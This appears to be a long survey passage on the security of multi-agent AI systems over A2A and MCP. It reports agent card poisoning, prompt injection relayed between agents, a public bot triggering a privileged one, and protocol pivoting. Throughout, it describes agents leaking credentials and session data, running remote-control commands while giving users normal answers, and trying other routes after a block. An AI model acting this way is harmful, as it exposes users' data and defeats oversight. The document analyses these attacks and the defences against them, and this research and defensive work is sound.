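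Even a genuine and unchanged card does not show that the agent can do what it advertises. The publisher writes the text for each skill, including its name, description, tags and examples. In the attack that Lotfi and colleagues describe, a malicious operator advertises a skill in a sensitive field, such as contract review. A client that needs the skill selects the agent, logs in and sends it confidential documents. Without breaking any rule of the protocol, the agent keeps the documents and returns an invented review, which the client may pass on to other agents.

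AGNTCY also points out that an A2A request has no field for the skill the client wants to use. The client describes the job in ordinary text, and the remote agent works out what to do. Without a standard record of which advertised skill the client relied on, a dispute about a bad result could be harder to settle.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that an accountable third party sign attestations for individual skills, each linking a skill to a particular agent and signing key for a limited period. Before sending a sensitive task, the client would have to verify the attestation with a key it had obtained independently of the card. The proposal does not specify who would test the agents or how.

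The paper acknowledges that an attestation would not cover an agent's behaviour while it runs. This exception is large because an agent that really can review contracts can also copy them. A false skill claim helps the attacker win the job, but the theft only requires the client to hand over the documents. Attestation would therefore protect clients more against invented or incompetent work than against theft. A client is better protected against theft by sending less data or by dealing only with operators it can hold to account, for example through a contract.

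### Instructions planted in the card

A2A defines no formal vocabulary for skills, so developers have to write their own matching rules or let a language model read the agent cards and choose an agent for each task. If a model reads the cards, whoever writes a card can put instructions in the model's input. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026, demonstrates this with a simulated hotel booking.

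Keysight built a host agent, its name for the client agent that plans and delegates work. The host downloaded and stored the cards of all its remote agents before any user made a request. One card, for a hotel-booking agent, had malicious instructions in its description. A user then submitted a booking request with a name, destination, dates and payment card details. To plan the job, the host gave its language model the user's request, a list of available tools and the full text of every stored agent card.

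The model's plan had an extra first step, which sent all the booking details to a web address controlled by the attacker. The second step delegated the booking to the hotel agent as expected. The host carried out both steps because each used a tool that the model was allowed to call. Unlike session smuggling, the attack worked before the client had opened any conversation with the remote agent.

Keysight illustrates the sequence with captures of the network traffic, but it does not name the model or give a success rate or number of attempts. The same article advertises new tests that simulate this attack in CyPerf, a product Keysight sells for testing network defences. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on a system with this design, but not how often it would succeed or how many real systems are built this way.

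The design also favoured the attacker. The host had one tool that could send data to any web address and another that could run code. A host that could send data only to approved addresses would have blocked the transfer even if the model had followed the instructions. The scenario also makes the additional harm hard to judge, because a malicious hotel agent would presumably have received most of the booking details through normal delegation. The more worrying result is that the card's author gained influence over the host's tools. Since the model read every stored card, a poisoned card might also affect tasks meant for other agents, although Keysight did not test this.

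Signing the card would not have helped, because the attacker wrote it and could have signed the malicious text. Ghumare advises developers to treat cards as untrusted input. A host could show its model only short, structured fields, which would leave less room for hidden instructions. Or it could let ordinary software choose the agent by matching tags, which would keep the card's text away from the model during selection but make matching less flexible.

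### Whether the protocol is at fault

Unit 42 said that agent session smuggling revealed no vulnerability in A2A, while Lotfi and colleagues found eleven. The two statements are compatible because Unit 42 was describing one attack and did not claim to have audited the rest of the specification. In that attack, the remote agent sends messages that the protocol permits, and the client's model makes a bad decision about their content.

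Lotfi and colleagues examined the rules for states, identifiers and permissions. They count a weakness when the specification permits steps that can defeat one of its own security goals and no rule prevents this. Their list of weaknesses does not include session smuggling. Their model represents which messages the parties may send and when, but not whether a question about the user's chat history is relevant to a news summary.

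These problems therefore need different remedies. An ownership check on contexts would not have stopped Unit 42's research assistant, because the assistant was a legitimate party to the conversation it abused. A model that never followed a planted instruction could still disclose client A's history to client B, because the server would present that history as B's own.

Lotfi and colleagues sent the two findings they considered most severe, context injection and multi-hop identity loss, to A2A's maintainers, along with proposed fixes. The researchers say the protocol's Technical Steering Committee has replied and is working with them on the specification. The committee does not appear to have published its own assessment, so it is unclear whether it regards the findings as flaws in the protocol or as matters for developers.

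As of October 2026, no published version of the specification appears to include a rule on context ownership. Version 1.0.1 came out in May, before the paper. AGNTCY quotes a section of the current working draft on approvals that an agent obtains mid-task. Under that section, A2A does not define what such an approval covers, how long it lasts or how it can be withdrawn, so the developer, the credential issuer or a protocol extension must do so. The section does not deal with contexts, and AGNTCY does not connect it with the work of Lotfi and colleagues. It does show the maintainers explicitly assigning a security decision to developers, where Lotfi and colleagues would prefer a rule that binds everyone.

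## Why agents obey other agents, and how an instruction spreads

An agent that accepts a hostile instruction can pass it to another agent with different tools. The second agent may follow the instruction because it comes from a fellow agent, even if it would refuse the same request from an unknown source. An attacker can then use an agent that reads public text, such as web pages or bug reports, to exploit the permissions of an agent that outsiders cannot contact directly.

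### What the receiving model sees

Models receive text labelled as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, but these labels become ambiguous when agents talk to each other. A client agent's message may carry the same "user" label as a person's request, while the reply to the client often arrives as tool output, as it did in Unit 42's logs. The model then has to infer from the text whether the sender has the right to give orders.

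A relayed instruction can also lose the signs of an attack. The first agent reads a stranger's forum post, perhaps with an urgent tone or an odd request. It may pass on only a summary, such as a request to save a file and upload it to a certain address. The second agent then receives a short, practical request from another agent it works with, which is the kind of task it was built for. A file-handling agent that demanded a reason for every request would be of little use. The second agent may obey even if its model reasons well, because its input may not show where the request began.

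### The same command by three routes

*The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of getting an agent to run a malicious command. The command installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the victim computer, a virtual machine the researchers had set up.

In the direct attack, the team put the malicious text into the prompt of an agent that could use the system's terminal. In the second attack, it hid the text in a document, in tiny white letters on a white background, and the agent retrieved the document when a user asked an ordinary question. The third attack involved two agents. One could read the poisoned document but had no terminal, while the other had a terminal and was assigned to carry out other agents' requests. The attack worked only if the first agent read the command and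 asked the second to run it.

The paper's results have changed considerably between versions:

| Route | Vulnerable models, earlier version | Vulnerable models, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The earlier figures strongly support the idea that models obey other agents more readily than they obey people. At least seven models ran the command when another agent sent it but not when they received it directly. In the current version, only Llama 4 did this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the poisoned document but not the other two attacks.

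A change of method probably explains much of the difference. In the earlier direct test, the team asked the agent to assess whether the text looked malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. The current version uses six prompts, which stress urgency or tell the model to ignore what it knows, and runs each one up to three times. The team counts a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeds, so the 100% figure means that every model complied at least once in up to 18 attempts. Requests from another agent still succeed more often on a stricter measure, the success rate of the best single prompt, which was 100% for those requests and 77.8% for the poisoned document.

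Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models implicitly trust other agents, but their experiment does not separate trust from two other possible causes. The second agent received the bare command, without the urgent wording that might have alerted it, and its job was to run commands. The team did not test whether the same agent would obey the same bare command from a person.

In a follow-up test with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ranking of the attacks reversed. The team replaced the terminal with a tool that only checks whether another computer responds. The direct and document attacks still got an extra command through the tool, but the two-agent attack failed on all three models because the second agent extracted the network address it needed and dropped the rest. When the team substituted a file-search tool that can also launch other programs, the two-agent attack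 worked again on all three. Narrow tools can therefore stop a relayed instruction, provided they have no options that let an attacker do more than the tool's intended task.

In the direct test, five models identified the command as malicious but ran it anyway. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. In all the successful document and two-agent attacks, the user still received a correct answer to the original question, with no sign that anything else had happened.

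### One instruction, three agents

The newest model in that study dates from July 2025. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Yashaswi Malla and Sandra Siby of New York University Abu Dhabi tested later models by giving the same browsing tasks to a single agent and to a crew of seven. The crew consisted of a dispatcher, a credential manager and five specialists, who could hand work to one another. The attacker controlled only the content of some web pages. The theft of session data through a forum post shows how an instruction moves between three of the specialists, each with a different job:

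1. The user asks for a product and adds that the crew should look online for known fixes if anything goes wrong, and apply them. The shopping agent reaches the checkout, gets a session error and asks the research agent for help.
2. The research agent finds the attacker's forum post. The post recommends saving the current session data to a file and uploading it to a site that supposedly validates it. The research agent cannot handle files, so it asks the file agent to save the data.
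3. The file agent, the only one with access to files on the disk, saves the data and reports back. The research agent then asks it to upload the file. By this point, the file agent has lost the information that the file contains login tokens, and it sends them to the attacker.

In the third step, the file agent becomes a confused deputy. The attacker has no access to the user's files or shopping session, but the file agent has legitimate access to the file and uses it on the attacker's behalf when the misled research agent asks. The research agent alone could not have uploaded the file. Dividing the tools among specialist agents should limit what one misled agent can do, but the limit is weak if that agent can ask another to act.

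The crew's normal division of labour spread the forum post among the agents, so the post did not need to include a request to pass it on. Other attacks include such a request, as in prompt infection, which Lee and colleagues demonstrated in earlier work and in which malicious text replicates itself from agent to agent. Lupinacci and colleagues, describing that work, say that more powerful models carry out such attacks more effectively.

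### What later models do

Malla and Siby ran the forum attack and a second attack 288 times each. In the second attack, an email links to a page that imitates Amazon's login, where the agents may enter the user's saved password. Each percentage below is the share of 36 runs in which the attacker obtained the complete credentials.

| Model | Fake login, one agent | Fake login, crew | Forum post, one agent | Forum post, crew |
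|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

The two largest increases occur where a single agent resisted well. Working alone, GPT-5.4 usually withheld the password and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never uploaded the session data, but crews using the same models often leaked them. GPT-5.2 was safer in a crew, but mainly because agents made mistakes. Malla and Siby examined 26 forum attacks that failed against crews using the two GPT models and found that in 22 of them, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool.

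A third attack, which can only work on a crew, tricked two agents into handing a task back and forth until the run crashed. It succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. It never succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually warned the user before reaching the second of the attacker's two sites. But under the standard instructions, that model's agents had already told the first site their role in the crew, and the attacker could use that information to design a less obvious approach.

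Some later models are better at detecting attacks, but may detect them too late. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of the forum runs, yet the attacker obtained the session data in 32%. These rates mean that at least 19 of the 23 runs that leaked the data also ended with a warning. The GPT models rarely warned anyone, even when they did not give up the data.

This experiment compares ways of organising agents, so it does not show whether a model trusts an agent more than a person. The crews may have done worse because each member saw only part of the situation. The forum test also favoured the attacker, because the user asked the agents to apply fixes they found online. All seven agents belonged to one program, so the results are less informative about agents that different companies run and connect over A2A.

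### A public bot that could call a privileged one

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports a similar weakness in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, the framework whose examples Unit 42 adapted for its demonstration. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Anyone can propose a change to the repository or report a problem there. One AI agent sorted the public's proposed changes and could read, label and comment on them. A second agent had more power and followed written commands, but it started only when a command appeared in a comment by someone with a recognised role in the project.

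The sorting agent posted its comments from an ordinary user account with the collaborator role. If an outsider could get it to post the right command, the repository's software would treat the command as a collaborator's comment and start the second agent. Lisichkin built a copy of the setup to test this. At first the sorting agent ignored his planted text, because its instructions were to apply the project's contribution guidelines. It posted the command once he presented it as a step the guidelines required, and the second agent then followed the instructions in the comment.

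The sorting agent was the confused deputy, since it used a collaborator's status on behalf of someone who had none. The attack didn't require the second agent's model to place special trust in other agents, because the software in front of it checked which account had posted the comment, and the account was genuine. Ordinary access control failed first, though a more sceptical model might still have refused the request.

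An attacker who controlled the second agent could steal a temporary credential that allowed editing other people's comments and submitting or dismissing reviews. The credential could not add a malicious change to the code. In Lisichkin's scenario, the attacker instead uses it to create a false record of approval for the change, hoping that a maintainer will accept it.

Google then introduced another pair of agents that had a more serious version of the same problem. One analysed problem reports from the public, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted person posted a command. The first could again start the second, and weaknesses in the second agent's command filter would then let an attacker run programs on its machine and copy its credentials. These included the bot account's long-lived access token and a key to Google Cloud. Outsiders could not tell what the token allowed. Google confirmed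 that the key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform, within a project used for managing GitHub.

Lisichkin reported the two problems on 2 and 5 June 2026. Google hardened the repository, and by 2 July the second pair of agents was gone. Google declined to pay a reward for the first report because a maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious change. It judged the second problem less severe than it appeared because code passes through an internal import and review step before it reaches the main codebase. Google had not yet decided on a reward for that report when Lisichkin published in August. He gives no severity score for either problem.

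Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The vulnerable configuration was real, but Lisichkin tested the first hand-over in his own copy and reports no attack that harmed the project. Other people had already tried to inject instructions into the sorting agent. Lisichkin mainly recommends giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions, and preventing one agent from starting a more powerful one unless the transfer passes a check that injected text cannot forge. A person's approval could serve as that check if it arrived through a channel the agents could not write to.

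### Protocol pivoting

In Mohiuddin's idea of protocol pivoting, an attacker also moves from a weakly protected agent to a more powerful position. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, defines it as an attack that enters through one protocol and exploits trust between protocols to reach capabilities available only through another. In June, Mohiuddin described the steps under the name Syed in an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated in the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not a standard.

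*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes a sequence in which a planted instruction first reaches an agent that uses MCP. That agent calls a tool that contacts an internal service, then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. The second agent then negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The draft does not report a test of this sequence and leaves it as "an area for further analysis".

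The flaws that organisations have fixed are narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, identifies them as server-side request forgery, an established web vulnerability in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. An MCP server can have this flaw if it contacts an address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. Anyone who influences the agent can then reach internal systems through the server.

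Google's high-severity flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its database tool. The fix adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and protects against a domain name that points to a different address after the check. At JPMorgan Chase, one of two tools for fetching documents checked addresses against an approved list, but the other fetched from any address it was given. Mohiuddin rates this flaw as medium severity and says the bank has fixed it. He also reports fixes by the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Rapid7 fixed its much less severe flaw in September. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal MCP servers had unresolved findings in early October, including one that handles veterans' claims.

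Press accounts have not clearly distinguished these flaws from the longer attack. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on the French site Developpez, states that in every case an attacker could make one agent pass malicious instructions to others. The security advisory for Google's tool, as Stanciuc summarises it, describes only a crafted input that makes the tool send a request to the wrong place. The advisory is evidence for the step in which an agent misuses an MCP tool, but not for the later hand-over to another agent.

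Vervier objects that protocol pivoting is essentially prompt injection. That seems right about how the attack begins, since the attacker still has to get a model to follow planted text. The separate name is useful mainly because it draws attention to the attack's later movement between protocols. As Syed argues, defences that treat each protocol in isolation do not address that movement. Lisichkin's findings illustrate the danger better than the flaws Mohiuddin reported, because one agent's output actually started another agent. However, the command travelled through comments on a code-hosting site, not through A2A.

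### Developers' rules on whom to obey

Some model developers have written rules for how a model should treat other agents. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a party's authority depends on its role in the conversation, and an AI agent can also be a user. When Claude delegates work to subagents, it acts as their user or operator (the business that deploys a model), and it should treat what they send back as information, not as orders. If an agent that lacks the authority to approve an action says that someone else has approved it, Claude should treat the message as a report of an approval, which may need confirming.

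OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules above those of developers and users. Text in a tool's output has no authority by default, so a model should treat instructions there as information unless someone higher in the chain has told it to follow them.

These rules address session smuggling directly, because a remote agent's reply should not be able to order the client to buy shares. They offer less protection when an agent passes an instruction to a subagent. A subagent should normally obey the agent that gives it work, so a misled agent can pass on an attacker's instruction with apparent authority. In Malla and Siby's forum attack, the research agent should be wary of the post under these rules, although the user had asked for fixes from such posts. The file agent received its request from an agent that could legitimately assign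 it work, so it would have needed another reason to refuse, such as noticing that the upload would expose a login token.

The available measurements of how well models follow such rules are indirect. In one version of their experiment, Malla and Siby added safety instructions to every agent, including one to ignore directions from third parties in web content. The forum attack's success rate fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether it worked alone or in a crew, but barely changed for crews using GPT-5.2. In the attack that made agents hand a task back and forth, the rate fell from 100% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 83% to 67% for GPT-5.2. The same instructions made little difference to how the Claude models handled the fake login page. Asking the agents to plan their steps first did not reliably help either, and it raised the forum attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 crews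 from 33% to 75%.

Labelling messages may help models apply the rules. In Han's experiment, the agent program that marked incoming A2A messages as untrusted had the lowest rate of successful attacks, but the programs also differed in other ways. None of these studies tested this directly by giving a model the same tools and an identically worded request from a user, a delegating agent and a subagent.

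## Checking messages and asking a human before an agent acts

A client agent's model will not detect every hostile message, so developers have proposed adding controls to the software around it. During a session, this software can compare each incoming message with the user's original request, keep the remote agent's text away from the component that chooses actions, or pause and ask a person before the agent acts.

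### Comparing each turn with the original request

Unit 42 recommends a check it calls context grounding. When the client opens a session, it records the purpose of the user's request as a "task anchor". It then compares every message from the remote agent with that anchor. If a message strays too far from the anchor, the client flags a possible hijacking and ends the session.

Suppose the financial assistant's user asks for AI market news, and the anchor reads "summarise recent news about AI companies". The research assistant asks whether the summary should cover chip makers as well as software firms. The question concerns the content of the summary, so the check lets it through and the financial assistant answers. The research assistant then asks for a purchase of 10 shares. Buying shares is not part of summarising news, so the client ends the session. The check has to run before the message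 reaches the model that can use the trading tool, because otherwise the purchase may go through before the client ends the session.

Unit 42 does not specify how to measure the distance between a message and the anchor. *Drift No More?* (2025), a study of how conversations drift from their goals over many turns, used two measures that a client could adapt: a score for similarity in meaning, and a language model's judgment of how well a turn fits the user's goal. The study applied them to simulated retail and airline customers, not to attacks. A similarity score may be a poor guide here, since a request to buy shares in an AI company resembles a request for news about AI companies. A language model should distinguish the two, but it has to read the attacker's text, which exposes it to prompt injection. Developers can limit the damage by giving the model no tools and accepting only a verdict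 from it.

Context grounding is weakest against on-topic questions whose answers would reveal too much. The research assistant might ask which companies the user owns shares in, so that the summary can focus on them. An honest research service could ask the same question, but the answer would reveal the user's portfolio. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes relevance to a task from authority to act. It describes Task Shield, an earlier system, as testing only relevance, because Task Shield checks whether each action contributes to the user's goal. An anchor would therefore have to state what the client may do and disclose, as well as the topic. For the news request, it might let the client share the subject, period and length of the summary, but nothing from the portfolio.

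The anchor also has to be kept outside the conversation. *Safeguarding AI Agents* (Fu, Chen and colleagues) reproduces the standing instructions of a client agent from Google's A2A examples, which tell the model to focus mainly on the most recent parts of the conversation. This makes sense when a user changes the subject, but during a smuggling attack the most recent parts are the attacker's messages.

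A fixed anchor becomes outdated when users change their minds. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) found that models did worse when users replaced or withdrew parts of a request, and that conversation length explained only part of the decline. A common error in one set of tests was putting the new value in the wrong field of a function call. The client has to update its anchor when the user revises the request, but it should accept revisions only from the user. Otherwise the remote agent could change the standard the client judges it by.

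Any threshold the client sets is a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured this trade-off in a related system, where a model sorts tools into categories such as spending or deleting so that users can forbid a whole category. In a simulation, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When it referred uncertain cases to the user, the share that could slip through without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary prompts rose to 7%.

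Those error rates show what happens when attacks are rare, although they are not rates for context grounding. If one message in a thousand were hostile, a check that missed 11% of hostile messages and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless ones would raise about 79 false alarms for every attack it caught. Ending the session whenever the check flagged a message would make delegation close to useless, and asking the user each time would add to a burden that people already handle badly. Unit 42 reports no test of context grounding, so it is not known how often it would catch smuggled instructions or interrupt honest agents.

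### Keeping a peer's words away from the planner

A client can avoid judging the remote agent's text if that text cannot choose actions. CaMeL, a design for single agents, achieves this with two language models. The planning model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model, which cannot call tools with side effects, reads untrusted text and extracts or summarises what the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. It can refuse a tool call that breaks a policy, such as one that would email private data to someone who is not allowed to read it.

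For the news request, the program might call the research assistant, have the quarantined model shorten the reply, and show the result to the user. If the reply contained an instruction to buy shares, only the quarantined model would process it. The program has no purchase step, and the reply cannot add one. This protection does not depend on any model detecting that the instruction is suspicious.

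Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents correctly treated it as data, but the coordinator's message to the notification agent included the summary with the instruction in it. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request, so the agent also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The team calls this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next.

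Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels, one for instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and one for values from tools, which the planner can refer to by name but cannot see. The interpreter rejects any call whose instruction text depends on a tool's output, and each value keeps a record of its origin when it passes to the next agent.

The team adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, by dividing its tools among specialist agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table gives the share that succeeded.

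| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These defenses also lead agents to complete fewer tasks. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from planning without seeing the data rather than from separating the channels between agents.

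The trade-off looks poor for those two models on these figures, since they lost about 14 points of task success in exchange for removing attacks that succeeded 1.5% of the time or never. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, because in a large test elsewhere, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. The argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee holds however an attacker words the injection.

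The guarantee covers only which actions the agents can take, so an attacker still has some influence. If a plan says to alert the user when the news is bad and otherwise do nothing, a remote agent can decide which happens by reporting false news, which the team calls branch steering. A plan written in advance also handles unforeseen clarification questions badly. The client could let the quarantined model answer them, but a hostile agent might then extract whatever data the plan had given that model. Policies on where data may go could prevent this, but the experiments did not use any.

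The tests also used agents arranged in a hierarchy under a single design. An A2A client can protect its own planner by treating everything a remote agent sends as data, whatever that agent does. But the client cannot make someone else's agent keep instructions and data separate when that agent passes the task on. A2A's separate message parts for text and data do not solve this, because the protocol does not control how the receiving agent's model interprets them.

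Other systems let the planner see more and track trust. Fides, which Zhou and Zhang compare with CaMeL, labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is and carries the labels through the agent's work. The protection depends on how accurate the labels are, and someone has to write the rules for when low-trust data may influence a protected decision.

### Asking a person through a separate channel

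Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence against smuggling. When the client's model proposes a sensitive action, the software around it pauses and shows the action to the user, who allows or refuses it.

The request for approval has to reach the person out-of-band, through a channel the model cannot write to or alter. Unit 42 suggests a fixed part of the application's interface or a push notification. If the model wrote the request, a remote agent that had influenced the model could also influence how the action was presented to the user. Fixed text avoids this because ordinary software fills in the action, amount and account from the pending operation. The approval must also be valid only for the exact operation the person approved.

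Human approval can stop only the actions that require it, so a rule covering trades and payments would not have stopped the financial assistant's leak. The developer could require approval for every outgoing message, but users would then face many more prompts, most of them for harmless messages.

People handle large numbers of prompts badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users of its coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

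In a more telling test, which the software vendor Hyrax reports second-hand, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic has since made automated review the default for many users. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The classifier is also another model, so it does not provide the independence that Unit 42 wants from a separate channel. Still, if the figures are right, a person clicking through prompts in a long session is a very weak safeguard.

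Fatigue also leads people to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

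Cutting the number of prompts does not necessarily make people more careful. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these excessive actions. In a second group, a model handled the safe actions and passed on only 10 prompts, including all seven for excessive actions, and people allowed 46.1%. A third group could set standing rules for categories such as spending. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The groups differed in several ways, and later recruits all went into the third, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fewer prompts.

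A session of about 11 minutes is also too short to show much about fatigue. Participants seem to have based their approvals on how useful or intrusive an action looked. Among those who saw every prompt, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post saying the user was travelling.

The information in an approval prompt matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient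 and the tool are allowed, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

The team gave 80 volunteers one of four interfaces and recorded 960 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
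| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, may have helped further, but the difference from showing the full log was small enough to be chance. Even with the best interface, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as with the short description. An interface like this suits a few serious decisions, such as payments, better than hundreds of routine ones.

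It also needs a reliable source for its statement of the combined effect. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which files came from which data without relying on the agent's account of its actions. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so the reviewer would get no warning about the rest. When it blocked actions without asking anyone, the share of runs in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

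Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several related operations within explicit limits, so that people decide only when the agent needs more authority or the limits are unclear. Someone still has to define those limits well.

### Which layer stopped the most attacks

Han's 900 test attacks over A2A show how much of the defense came from the model and how much from the software around it. Han placed a gateway between each agent program and its language model to record everything the model received and returned. A separate judging agent then classified each run twice. The two classifications agreed in 806 runs, and people settled the other 94.

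Of the 657 attacks that failed, the model itself stopped 575 (88%), and the agent programs blocked the other 82. This comparison somewhat understates how effective the agent programs were, because they had a chance to act only in the 325 runs where the model had complied. They blocked about a quarter of those.

Blocking sometimes worked well. In tests of one version of the attack on Kimi, a Chinese model, OpenClaw's controls kept the attacker out in all 20 runs even though the model never refused outright, while Claude Code let the attacker through every time. More often, a blocked model tried another route to the same result, so a block helped only if it covered every route. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes agents persisting in a similar way after a user denies permission.

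How readily a model refused depended on how the agent program presented the message. Han tested whether Hermes's warning about untrusted senders explained its low rate of successful attacks by replacing the warning with neutral wording. For one combination of model and attack, Hermes had resisted all 20 attempts with the warning, but the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs without it. Warnings also reduced attacks through other kinds of input. Attacks through a malicious tool that was already installed succeeded in 95% of runs without a warning, but the model refused every time when there was one. When the agent had a memory left over from an earlier successful attack, a warning cut the success rate from 35% to zero.

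Han concludes that labelling content as it enters the agent was the most decisive defence. Labelling certainly took few resources, but the evidence for it is narrower than the evidence for the main result. Each condition had only 20 runs, and Han chose the A2A case because Hermes differed most from the other programs there. The attacker also followed a fixed script, but a real attacker could adapt to the warning. A label works by helping the model recognise an attack, but the same model given identical input sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

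Han's agents accepted any task from any caller with a valid login, so the success rates are an upper limit for this kind of access. If the agents had let only certain callers use skills that run programs, an attacker would have needed a more powerful credential before the model's judgement mattered.

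## How a delegation chain loses the user's identity and limits

Agents in a chain could overstep what the user allowed even if every model ignored injected instructions, because most of the agents cannot check who the user is or what the user said. Each A2A agent authenticates only to the next agent in the chain, so the user's name and conditions reach later agents only if each agent copies them into its next message.

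### What each agent can verify

Suppose the traveller asks the planning agent (A) for a toll-free drive to the airport. To choose a departure time, the agents may read Thursday's calendar entries but no others. A delegates the route to the mapping company's routing agent (B), which asks a traffic agent (C) when the roads will be clear. C then requests access to the calendar.

| Receiver | Immediate caller | Original user | Purpose | Limits |
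|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, planning agent | Verified: the traveller | Verified | The traveller's own words | The traveller's own words |
| B, routing agent | Verified: A | A's word only | A's description | A's description |
| C, traffic agent | Verified: B | B's word only | B's description | B's description |
| Calendar service | Verified only if the token or login identifies it | Verified if the token names the user | Unknown | The token's scope |

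B might shorten the condition about Thursday by accident or drop it on purpose, and C could not tell. The calendar service could enforce the condition against every agent, but only if the token includes it. If the scope is just "read calendar", the service will return the whole year. AGNTCY points out that services further down the chain can't check a request against the traveller's goal either, because the goal is free-form prose.

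*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, finds a similar gap in the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents. These controls can restrict which kinds of tool an agent may use, but the service at the end of the chain receives the agent's identity without the user's limits.

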